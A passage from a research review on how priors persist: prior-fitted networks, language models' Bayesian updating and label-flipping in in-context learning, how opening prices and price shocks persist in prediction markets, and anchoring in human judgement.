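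Hülskamp and colleagues trace a PFN's error on real data to three causes: even exact Bayesian inference leaves uncertainty when the table is finite, the network only approximates that inference, and real tables differ from the synthetic ones used in pretraining. Better pretraining reduces only the approximation error. The effect of the mismatch between real and synthetic tables is still unmeasured. Disagreement between separately trained networks may indicate it, though networks that share assumptions can agree and still be wrong. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) instead checks whether each real benchmark task has a similar synthetic task.

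Despite these limits, PFNs now lead benchmarks of real tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026), its developer's report, states that the model's strongest version beat every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. That margin corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four. By September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest version of that model won 79 and 82 per cent of comparisons against two configurations of AutoGluon 1.6, a system that combines many models. Synthetic priors evidently suit many real tables, but a benchmark average is a poor guide to performance on an unusual one. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a PFN works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior.

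### Coin flips in the prompt

An experimenter can estimate a language model's prior by asking for a prediction before giving any evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 versions of an unfinished sentence about a coin flip and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads 60 to 80 per cent, even when the prompt stated a different rate. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated rate slightly better, mainly when it was 0 or 100 per cent. Among Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

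Putting example flips in the prompt worked better than describing the coin. As few as three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the true rate, though a gap remained even with 100.

To study the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues used 100 flips of a coin whose rate of heads changed from 75 to 25 per cent halfway through. They compared the models with a beta prior whose counts of heads and tails, a and b, fade over time:

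$$a\leftarrow\gamma a+[\text{heads}],\qquad b\leftarrow\gamma b+[\text{tails}],\qquad \text{estimate}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each bracket is 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, with Llama 3.1 8B at 0.88. At 0.88, the prior's imaginary flips shrink to 8 per cent of their original weight after 20 real ones. Old real flips lose weight at the same rate, as in the slot-machine estimates with a fixed step size, so the estimate can be only about as precise as one based on 16 flips.

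Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mostly from poor priors, not faulty updating. Discounting old flips would be faulty updating if the coin never changed, but their test coin did change, so some discounting was sensible. The models may discount less when a coin is stable.

A newer test, *BayesBench* (2026), gave models 100 coin flips one at a time and compared their predictions with those from a uniform prior. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100. The prompt was to predict the next flip, so some of this overconfidence may come from choosing the likelier side instead of reporting its probability.

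### When to consider a richer kind of rule

Sometimes the data in a prompt fit none of the rules a learner is considering. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a task in which each of 16 ordered positions is labelled "yes" or "no", and noise flips 8 per cent of the labels. Under the simple rules, every position from some threshold upwards is a "yes". Under the richer rules, only positions within an interval are "yes", so the labels return to "no" at the top. A few unexpected "no" labels near the top could therefore reflect noise, isolated exceptions, a threshold that has moved or the end of an interval.

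In one version, the learner can pay to start using the richer rules. Paying is worthwhile only if the expected gain over the remaining rounds exceeds the price, so an interval often becomes the most likely explanation well before paying makes sense. Small networks trained on the task weighed price against gain almost as an exact Bayesian would, but language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did not. When paying was optimal, the language models' predicted labels had moved towards the interval rule 53 to 65 per cent of the time, yet ten of the thirteen models never chose to pay.

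Li and colleagues also trained small networks only to predict labels, using data in which a quarter of the sequences followed an interval rule. They then trained the networks for another 20,000 steps, with or without the interval sequences. The objective was either the log score or a reward that favours extreme probabilities.

They estimated each network's implied prior by comparing its predictions with those of exact Bayesian predictors. To measure its response to evidence, they used pairs of histories, D and D′, that every threshold rule explains equally well but of which only D points to an interval:

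$$\text{response}=\frac{\operatorname{logit}q(D)-\operatorname{logit}q(D')}{\operatorname{logit}p(D)-\operatorname{logit}p(D')}$$

Here q is the probability the network assigns to the label that the interval rule predicts at a test position, p is the exact Bayesian probability under the original prior, and logit means log-odds. A Bayesian who starts with a lower prior also responds less at first, so Li and colleagues compared each network with a Bayesian who had the same prior.

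Removing the interval sequences cut the implied prior from 0.25 to about one in 25 million. The networks then recognised intervals seven steps later than a Bayesian with the original prior, but no later than a Bayesian with the new prior, and their response stayed within 0.03 of the latter's. Training had changed the networks' prior but not how they updated on evidence. Rewarding extreme probabilities made their log-odds eight to ten times as large but did not change the prior.

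Retraining the networks on their original data and objective restored the prior within 200 to 600 steps, at most 3 per cent of the training that had lowered it. One likely reason is that the networks had kept the relevant information, since a linear readout could still recover the evidence for an interval from their activations almost as well as before. By contrast, a network that had never trained on intervals had a response of zero, like a Bayesian with a prior of zero.

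Arora and colleagues had similarly found that modest fine-tuning of their small models on one text source strongly changed the prior over sources but not what the models had learned about each source.

The result is less clear in language models. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with short LoRA training of OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1, using one random seed. Removing the interval sequences roughly halved the implied prior, from 0.35 to 0.17 and 0.16, but weakened the response by 0.2 to 0.4 more than the lower prior would explain. None of the 14 public checkpoints they tested behaved like a Bayesian with a small prior. After three unexpected positions, the checkpoints' responses were between 0.09 and 0.43, while a Bayesian's response would be above 0.80 even with a prior of 0.005.

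### Labels that contradict pretraining

Label-flipping tests give a model examples that contradict what it learned in pretraining. A tester might swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on every film review in the prompt, then ask the model to label a new review.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples and concluded that the models cannot learn flipped labels. The main evidence is an "override rate" of zero, but the rate must be zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The paper's other figures show that the models partly followed the examples. With eight flipped examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label for 53 per cent of film reviews, up from about 10 per cent with no examples.

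More examples can help a model override its priors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models learned flipped labels on some tasks, and the attention-based models improved most as the number of examples grew.

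Gao and Gao measured the two influences separately. They gave Qwen3 models twelve examples with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then the same prompt with the labels exchanged. The log-odds of the label that the examples call for are R + P with natural labels and R − P with flipped ones, where R is the pull of the examples and P is the pull of the words' ordinary meanings:

| Model | Examples (R) | Word meaning (P) | Log-odds of flipped label | As a probability |
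|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 74% |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.55 | 63% |

Larger models follow flipped labels because the influence of the examples grows faster with model size than the influence of word meaning, even though the influence of word meaning also grows. Instruction training multiplied both influences by about 2.5, which left their balance almost unchanged. In a related test with images, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

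Whether the prior should persist depends on what the user meant. If the labels are a deliberate code, the model should follow the examples, but if someone mixed up two columns, the labels' ordinary meanings give the right answers.

Examples in a prompt can also override a prior too easily. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models descriptions of animals to label "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples in the prompt were labelled "cat", the models labelled at most 12 per cent of new dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the examples included both labels. Qwen3 8B labelled 42 per cent correctly with seven "cat" labels and none with eight.

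Liu accepts that eight identical labels are strong Bayesian evidence that the answer is always the same, but argues that another result does not fit a Bayesian account. When the examples carried a mixture of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models still gave "dog" a probability of less than 0.2 per cent, although in Liu's view a Bayesian should treat such labels as uninformative. Whether a Bayesian should do so depends on the prior. In most lists, the labels already shown are the only ones in use, and a Bayesian who had learned this from the training text would also avoid "dog".

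## Opening prices and price shocks in prediction markets

New information reaches a prediction market only through trades, and every trade risks money, so traders who think a price is wrong may correct only part of the error. In a market with an automated market maker, the operator's opening price can therefore still influence prices no matter how much trading takes place. The strength of this influence depends mainly on the liquidity parameter b.

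### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) starts with a rule that pays a single forecaster b log r plus a constant, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting exactly what they believe.

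Hanson turned the logarithmic scoring rule into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast. A trader who does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. If b, the multiplier on the log score, is 100 and a trader raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, the trader gains 100 log(0.80/0.50), or 47, if the event happens, and loses 100 log(0.50/0.20), or 92, if it does not. Because each trader pays off the previous one, the operator's total cost depends only on the opening and final forecasts, however many people trade in between.

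In practice traders buy shares that pay 1 if the event happens ("yes" shares) or 1 if it does not ("no" shares). Let p₀ be the opening price of a yes share and q the number of yes shares sold, minus the number of no shares sold. For trades in yes shares, the total that traders have paid is

$$C(q)=b\log\left(p_0e^{q/b}+1-p_0\right)$$

The current price is the slope of this cost function:

$$p=\frac{p_0e^{q/b}}{p_0e^{q/b}+1-p_0}$$

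*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) gives the price in this form. It is simpler in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{q}{b}$$

The opening price plays the same role in this sum as the prior does in Bayes' rule for a yes-or-no hypothesis, and each share bought adds 1/b. If people bought the same number of shares whatever the opening price, the opening price's persistence share in log-odds would be exactly 1. The persistence share falls below 1 because people buy fewer shares when the price opens near their own estimate.

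*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) sets the opening price with a parameter that works like shares already sold. With b = 100, opening at 0.80 has the same effect on later prices as opening at 0.50 and selling 139 shares. These imaginary shares resemble the imaginary patients in a beta prior.

The operator's loss is limited to b log(1/p₀) if the event happens and b log(1/(1−p₀)) if it does not. The loss approaches these limits as traders push the price to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second. With b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, the limit is 69 in both cases. With an opening price of 0.10, it is 230 if the event happens and 11 if it does not. An operator who thinks the event has a 10 per cent chance therefore expects to lose at most 33 by opening at 0.10, compared with 69 by opening at 0.50. Hanson shows that opening at one's own probability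 always minimises the expected loss, so an operator has a financial reason to choose an informed prior.

The LMSR can also handle bets on combinations of events. A bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday leaves the market's probability of rain on Monday unchanged. Hanson considers this an advantage, because people can trade on what they know without disturbing anything else. It also means that an opening probability stays the same until somebody trades on that question.

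### What a limited budget can do

Suppose b is 100, the opening price is 0.50, and a trader believes the probability is 0.80. Buying yes shares until the price reaches p costs

$$b\log\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$$

Reaching 0.80 takes 139 shares and costs about 92. A trader with only 50 to spend can buy 83 shares, and the price stops at about 0.70. The result depends heavily on b:

| b | Cost of moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 | Price after this trader spends up to 50 | Operator's maximum loss |
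|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 7 |
| 100 | 92 | 0.70 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 916 | 0.52 | 693 |

If the operator had opened the middle market at 0.60, the same 50 would have taken the price to 0.76. The persistence share is therefore 0.61. The share is e^(−m/b) for any buyer who spends a budget m without reaching their own estimate. A trader with 100 to spend would reach their estimate of 0.80 from either opening price, so the share would be zero.

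Fees can preserve an opening price even when traders have plenty of money. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, a buyer pays the market price divided by 1 − τ, where τ is the fee rate. With a 2 per cent fee and traders who all believe 0.50, buying yes shares is worthwhile only when the yes price is below 0.49, and buying no shares only when it is above 0.51. An opening price between 0.49 and 0.51 would therefore not move.

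### The opening price after trading settles

A trader who cares only about expected profit and has enough money moves the price all the way to their own estimate. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) relies on this property in describing an LMSR market for AI traders. When every trader behaves this way, the first trade removes the opening price's influence, but each later trade also removes the information from earlier trades. The final price is therefore just the last trader's estimate, as Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014) point out in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*.

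The outcome is better if traders treat the current price as a summary of earlier traders' information. Abernethy and colleagues describe a version in which all traders have private samples of the same size and the final price is a simple average of the opening price and the traders' estimates. After nine traders, the opening price would have a weight of one tenth.

Most people also dislike risk, which gives them a reason to stop before the price reaches their own estimate. A standard way to model this is exponential utility. Trader i values wealth W at −e^(−W/T_i), where T_i is the trader's risk tolerance, an amount of money. Suppose this trader gives the event a probability of π_i and already holds q_i yes shares. Buying a little more at price p gains 1 − p per share if the event happens and loses p if it does not. The gain is worth less to someone who will already be richer if the event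 happens, by a factor of e^(−q_i/T_i). The trader therefore stops when

$$\pi_i(1-p)\,e^{-q_i/T_i}=(1-\pi_i)\,p$$

Write ℓ_i for the log-odds of the trader's estimate and ℓ for those of the price. Taking logarithms gives

$$q_i=T_i\,(\ell_i-\ell)$$

A trader with a risk tolerance of 100 therefore holds 100 shares for every unit by which their log-odds exceed the market's. A negative number means no shares. The market maker's formula requires ℓ = ℓ₀ + Σq_i/b, where ℓ₀ is the log-odds of the opening price. Substituting the holdings gives the equilibrium price:

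$$\ell=\frac{b\,\ell_0+\sum_iT_i\,\ell_i}{b+\sum_iT_i}$$

The persistence share of the opening price in log-odds is therefore

$$\frac{b}{b+\sum_iT_i}$$

The market maker counts as one more trader, with a risk tolerance of b, who believes the opening price. The formula resembles κ/(κ+n) for a beta prior, but traders' willingness to bear risk takes the place of the sample size n, so evidence affects the price only if someone bets on it. A hundred well-informed people who each risk very little may move the price less than one rich trader who is wrong.

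Suppose b is 100 and all the traders believe 0.80. If their risk tolerances add up to 300, the opening price keeps a quarter of the weight. A market that opened at 0.50 then settles at 0.74, and one that opened at 0.20 settles at 0.67. The price stays there because nobody wants to trade further. If the risk tolerances add up to 1,900, the opening price keeps only 5 per cent of the weight, and a market that opened at 0.50 settles at 0.79.

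In *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, Chen and Pennock (2012; first published in 2007) derive the same equivalence in the opposite direction. Their market maker has a fixed probability for each outcome and a utility function for money. It accepts any small trade at the price that keeps its expected utility constant, whereas an ordinary trader would try to increase expected utility. With exponential utility, its prices exactly match those of the LMSR, and its fixed probabilities are the opening prices.

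Chen and Pennock also prove that if two market makers have the same maximum loss, neither can be harder to move than the other at every price. A designer who makes an opening price of 0.50 harder to move must therefore let the price move more easily at some other levels or accept a larger maximum loss.

*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) likewise finds that, with exponential utility, the limiting price is a geometric mean of all participants' risk-adjusted beliefs, including the market maker's. Averaging log-odds, as above, is the same as taking a geometric mean of the odds.

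The equilibrium assumes that traders return to adjust their positions. By Abernethy and colleagues' formula, a trader on a single visit moves the market's log-odds a fraction T_i/(b+T_i) of the way to the trader's own. With b = 100 and ten traders who each have a risk tolerance of 25, the opening price has a weight of 11 per cent after everyone has traded once and 29 per cent at equilibrium. At first, the most recent traders have too much influence, and some of it disappears as the others return.

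### Three kinds of error

*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of trader to divide the error in a market price into three parts. The first is the gap between the truth and the price that traders would settle on if they traded only with each other. The second is the gap between that price and the one they would settle on with the market maker present. The third is the gap between the price with the market maker and the current price.

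Sampling error is the gap between the truth and the price that traders would reach by themselves, and it arises because each trader has only a noisy estimate. If their estimates are independent and centred on the truth, and their risk tolerances are not too unequal, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of traders. Dudík and colleagues do not consider errors that traders share, which would not average out as more traders joined.

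Market-maker bias is the gap between the price that traders would reach by themselves and the equilibrium with the market maker. This is where the opening price persists. For a yes-or-no market that opens at 0.50, Dudík and colleagues' approximation for small b becomes

$$\text{bias}\approx-\frac{b}{\sum_iT_i}\;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

where p̄ is the price that traders would reach by themselves. The formula agrees with the equilibrium above. When traders with a total risk tolerance of 1,900 all believe 0.80, it gives a bias of −0.012, against an exact value of −0.011.

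Convergence error is the gap between the equilibrium price and the current one. It shrinks with each trade, but more slowly when b is small, because traders then buy or sell fewer shares at each visit and need more visits to reach the positions they want. Dudík and colleagues simulated a market with ten traders and five possible outcomes. By their formula, reducing the squared convergence error tenfold in that market takes about 115 trades with b = 0.1 and about 1,150 with b = 0.01.

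The operator therefore faces a trade-off. In the simulations, a larger b gave lower error in markets that ran only briefly, and a smaller b was better when there were many trades. The best b also depends on who trades. Dudík and colleagues advise raising b in proportion to the cash traders are willing to spend, to keep the bias constant as a market grows.

"Bias" here means the distance between the market price and the price the traders would have agreed on without a market maker. The traders' price may be wrong. If they all believe the probability is 0.80 and it is actually 0.70, the market that settled at 0.74 is closer to the truth than one with no market maker would be. As with shrinkage in statistics, an opening price helps when it is informed and the traders are few or overconfident.

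### Random shocks to 817 markets

Measuring persistence in a real market requires changing the price for a reason unrelated to the event. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) did this on the website Manifold in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. Users create most of Manifold's markets, commonly with an opening price of 50 per cent. Traders used a play currency called Mana, which they could not convert back into dollars but could, at the time, donate to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar. The site's prices were well calibrated, so events priced near 40 per cent happened about 40 per cent of the time.

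Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi assigned 817 markets at random to three groups. In one group they bought yes shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought no shares until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They made one bet in each market and then recorded its price every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days. The difference between the two groups they had bet on started at about 10 points:

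| Time after the bet | Difference, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 0.75 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 0.69 |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 0.56 |

Prices recovered by about a quarter in the first week and then much more slowly. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets whose questions had already been settled, so their prices no longer depended on trading. Without those markets, the difference at 60 days was 5.9 points. The interval at 60 days is wide, so it is unclear how much of the decline after the first month was real.

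After 60 days, prices in the group that Rasooly and Rozzi had pushed up were 4.4 points above those in the untouched group, and prices in the group they had pushed down were 1.2 points below. Without the settled markets, the differences were 3.3 and 2.6 points, and a formal test after one week could not rule out equal effects, so this is weak evidence that traders correct downward pushes more readily than upward ones.

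Some markets recovered faster than others. The next table compares the difference that remained after a week:

| Characteristic of the market | Difference where present or above the median | Difference elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Total trading | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
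| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |

Every comparison goes in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5 per cent level. In the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), prices recovered by 37 per cent in a week. These characteristics were not randomly assigned, and busy markets tend to have several of them at once, so the comparisons cannot show which one speeds up recovery.

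A follow-up tested whether money would make a difference. In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in Sweepcash, a currency that traders could redeem for about a dollar per unit. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. The initial 8-point difference between the two groups shrank substantially over six days, but average prices stayed higher every day in the markets they had pushed up. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, perhaps because the Sweepcash markets were busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, prices recovered by 43 per cent with Sweepcash and 51 per cent with Mana. The sample was small, and Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025, before all of them had a full week of data.

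### Persistence without persuasion

The effect may have lasted because traders took the new price as evidence. Someone who sees a market move from 40 to 45 per cent may suspect that the buyer knew something, or may simply anchor on the new price. A shock can also persist without changing anyone's beliefs.

Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with Manifold's basic pricing rule and eleven traders whose beliefs never changed. Each trader had 100 to spend, and the market maker held 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares. After an outsider pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.55, the traders reversed only about 40 per cent of the move, however long the simulation ran. Reversing all of it would have required them to take more risk than they wanted.

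The formula for the opening price predicts almost the same result. Near 0.50, this market maker's price responds to trades as an LMSR's would with b = 1,000. The simulated traders' combined risk tolerance, which falls as they commit more of their wealth, is about 660. The predicted persistence share is therefore 1,000/1,660, or 0.60.

The formula applies because an outsider who buys Q yes shares in an LMSR market and keeps them adds Q/b to the log-odds, just as a higher opening price would. If nobody's beliefs change, a shock has the same effect on the equilibrium as a change in the opening price that adds the same amount to the log-odds.

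Persuasion adds to this effect, because traders move their beliefs toward the market price. When Rasooly and Rozzi let the simulated traders replace their own beliefs entirely with the market price, the shock did not fade at all. Prices recovered faster on questions that were also on Metaculus, which fits this account, since traders on those questions had another source of estimates. The simulated price recovered further when there were more traders or when they agreed more closely.

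Even highly persistent price shocks may reduce accuracy only slightly. A price that is 3.75 points off in a random direction, the average displacement after a week, adds only about 0.0014 to the expected Brier score. A displacement of that size would matter little for most uses of a forecast, but it could matter to someone with a reason to make an event look slightly more likely than it is.

### Shocks that disappeared

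Earlier experiments found much less persistence. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed $500 and $1,000 bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The bets visibly moved the odds and tended slightly to draw other people's money to the same horse, but the net effect was close to zero. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and their effect vanished within about 20.

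For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Rhode and Strumpf made random trades in the Iowa Electronic Market on the 2000 US presidential election. The trades totalled roughly $3,300, about 2 per cent of the market's volume. Prices moved considerably at first but typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours. Iowa ran two linked markets on the election, one on who would win the most votes and one on the candidates' vote shares. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one of them, prices in the other hardly moved.

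The researchers also studied trades that other people made, apparently to influence opinion. On 15 October 2004, a single trader's sales on the website TradeSports drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Within five minutes of the start, the remaining effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A 13-point fall that September took up to an hour to reverse. In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, prices usually returned to their earlier levels within days of an alleged manipulation, though the researchers could not rule out that real news had moved them.

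### False popularity

Researchers have run similar experiments on popularity, where a person who follows the crowd risks much less than a trader. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), 12,207 people listened to songs by unknown bands on a website and could download the ones they liked. Salganik and Watts showed some of them reversed popularity figures, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

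In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported a randomised experiment on a news website where users voted comments up or down. They gave some new comments one fake upvote and others one fake downvote. A fake upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final rating by an average of 25 per cent. A fake downvote had no lasting effect on the average rating, because other users corrected it with upvotes.

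The song and comment experiments come closer to testing an opening value than the market experiments do, especially the comment experiment, where the false vote came at the beginning. But neither involved a price. A trader can profit from correcting a wrong price, whereas a listener gains nothing from correcting a song's download count. The two experiments therefore mainly measure how far people follow the counts and votes they see.

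*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers a reason why false popularity sometimes fades. If enough people ignore the ranking and choose what they think is best, their choices raise the better option's popularity, which leads others to choose it too. This could explain why the best songs recovered while most others did not. It works only if some people judge for themselves and can notice a difference in quality.

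### Why the results differ

The most important difference between Camerer's experiment and Rasooly and Rozzi's is that Camerer withdrew his bets. At a racetrack, the winners share a pool of all the stakes, so the odds depend on how much money is on each horse. Once Camerer cancelled a bet, it could affect the odds only through its influence on other bettors, which was close to zero. Rasooly and Rozzi kept their shares, so their result also includes the direct effect of their trades on the price. The two results are therefore compatible.

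Withdrawal cannot explain why the Iowa and TradeSports prices recovered, because traders there dealt with each other and no automated market maker supported the opening price. With b = 0, the derivation above implies that an outsider who buys Q shares and keeps them makes a lasting change of Q/ΣT_i in the log-odds. If the traders' risk tolerances add up to 10,000, a purchase of 100 shares moves a price of 0.50 to only about 0.5025 in the long run. The same purchase may move the price much further at first if few offers are open. Such a market should therefore show large initial moves and quick recoveries.

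The Iowa market also had about a thousand active investors, while the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders. Traders betting on a presidential election can consult polls, news coverage and other betting markets, so few have to rely on one market's price. A fall from 54 to 10 in three minutes with no news is also easy to recognise as an attack. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a 5-point move may last longer because it looks plausible.

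The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the Iowa experiment consisted of 15 bets in two related markets. It could show that most of a large move disappeared within hours, but ordinary price changes over several weeks would easily have hidden a remaining effect of a point or two. Rasooly and Rozzi used hundreds of markets in order to detect effects that small.

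### From price shocks to opening prices

Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment is only indirect evidence about opening prices. They excluded markets that were less than a week old or had fewer than ten traders, so some traders had already bet against the opening price and helped set the price that the experiment's bets then changed.

An opening price should usually influence traders less than a price shock does. Traders who know that a site commonly opens its markets at 50 per cent have little reason to treat that figure as informative, whereas a sudden move in an established market might mean that someone has news. Traders may give more weight to an opening price of 12 per cent set by an informed operator, and may be justified in doing so.

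The part of the effect that comes from risk and limited money could be stronger or weaker for an opening price than for a later price shock. A new market has few traders, so the opening price initially carries more weight than it would later, but that weight also has more time to fade. Manifold markets that had settled by July 2024 had grown to an average of 47 traders. Randomly assigning different opening prices to otherwise similar new markets would measure the combined effect directly.

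An uninformed opening price does the most harm on questions about unlikely events. Suppose traders agree that an event has a 5 per cent chance, but an LMSR market opens at 50 per cent and the opening price keeps a quarter of the weight. The price settles at 9.9 per cent, nearly double the traders' estimate, and none of them wants to buy another "no" share at that price.

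## Anchors in human and language-model judgement

A trader may move an estimate towards a market price because the price might contain information. People also move their estimates towards numbers they have just watched someone pick at random, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic experiment, in which participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each participant first judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

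### The anchoring index

The usual measure of the effect is the anchoring index:

$$\text{anchoring index}=\frac{\text{typical estimate after high anchor}-\text{typical estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor}-\text{low anchor}}$$

This is the persistence share with the anchors as starting values. For the United Nations question, it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

The index depends partly on which anchors the experimenter picks. If the wheel had stopped at 95 instead of 65 and people had still answered 45, the index would have been 0.24. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) therefore had a separate group estimate each quantity without an anchor. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This makes results comparable across questions about rivers, populations and prices.

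Anchors also influence experienced professionals. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports an experiment with trial judges who averaged more than 15 years' experience. The judges read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison, and they knew that a computer science student had supplied the demand. Those who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, again an anchoring index of about 0.36. The demand influenced inexperienced law students to a similar degree.

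An anchor can also change a judgement without changing the decision based on it. One group of Iowa physicians saw an irrelevant low number and put a patient's chance of a blood clot in the lung at 23 per cent, while another saw an irrelevant high number and put it at 53 per cent. The two groups chose similar treatments.

Sometimes people supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The group that saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median estimate of 512, and the group that saw them in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably each group multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

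### Two explanations and what they predict about time

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards more plausible values and stop too soon. In a later version of the theory, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who does not know the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, and work downwards until a figure seems plausible. Because the plausible values form a range, people who start outside it stop near the end closest to their anchor.

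Mussweiler and colleagues object that adjustment cannot explain the effect of a plausible anchor, because people would have no reason to adjust from it. They propose selective recall, which they call selective accessibility. To compare the African share with 65 per cent, people consider whether it might be 65, and so remember facts that fit, such as that Africa is a huge continent. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when people make their estimate. In one of the group's experiments, people compared the average price of a German car with either 20,000 or 40,000 marks. Those who had seen the higher price were quicker to recognise words like "Mercedes" and "BMW", and those who had seen the lower price were quicker to recognise the names of cheaper cars.

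The two explanations differ on how long an anchor's effect should last. If the effect comes from starting at a particular number, it should fade as people forget the number, unless they remember their earlier answer and repeat it. If it comes from the facts people recalled, it can last as long as those facts stay easier to recall than others. A third explanation is that the number remains active in memory. In that case the effect should be the shortest, because people meet dozens of other numbers in an ordinary day.

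Mussweiler (2001), in *The durability of anchoring effects*, put a week between the comparison with the anchor and the estimate, and still found an anchoring effect. Killingsworth and Izbiky, in *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, describe that effect as undiminished, but they also cite a 2008 experiment by Blankenship and colleagues in which the effect was smaller after a week than immediately. In that experiment, the effect did not last if people were busy with another mental task when they saw the anchor, which suggests that thinking about the anchor helps to preserve its effect. Killingsworth and Izbiky's own test with 176 people found no significant effect of delay, but the delay was a three-minute comedy video, and they calculated that a reliable test would have needed about 1,800 people.

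These results favour selective recall, but other evidence does not. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, randomly varied many features of the task. It found larger effects when people were under mental load and when the anchor was more extreme, and concluded that the overall pattern fits adjustment better than selective recall.

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) then tested the most direct prediction of the adjustment theory, that people with less time to adjust will stay closer to the anchor. Four preregistered studies with 898 people found no such effect. The first was a weak test, since people with a time limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. The other three used different tasks and time limits, and in two of them the anchoring effect itself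 largely or wholly disappeared. Röseler and colleagues also consider selective recall refuted by failed replications, but still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes another explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme.

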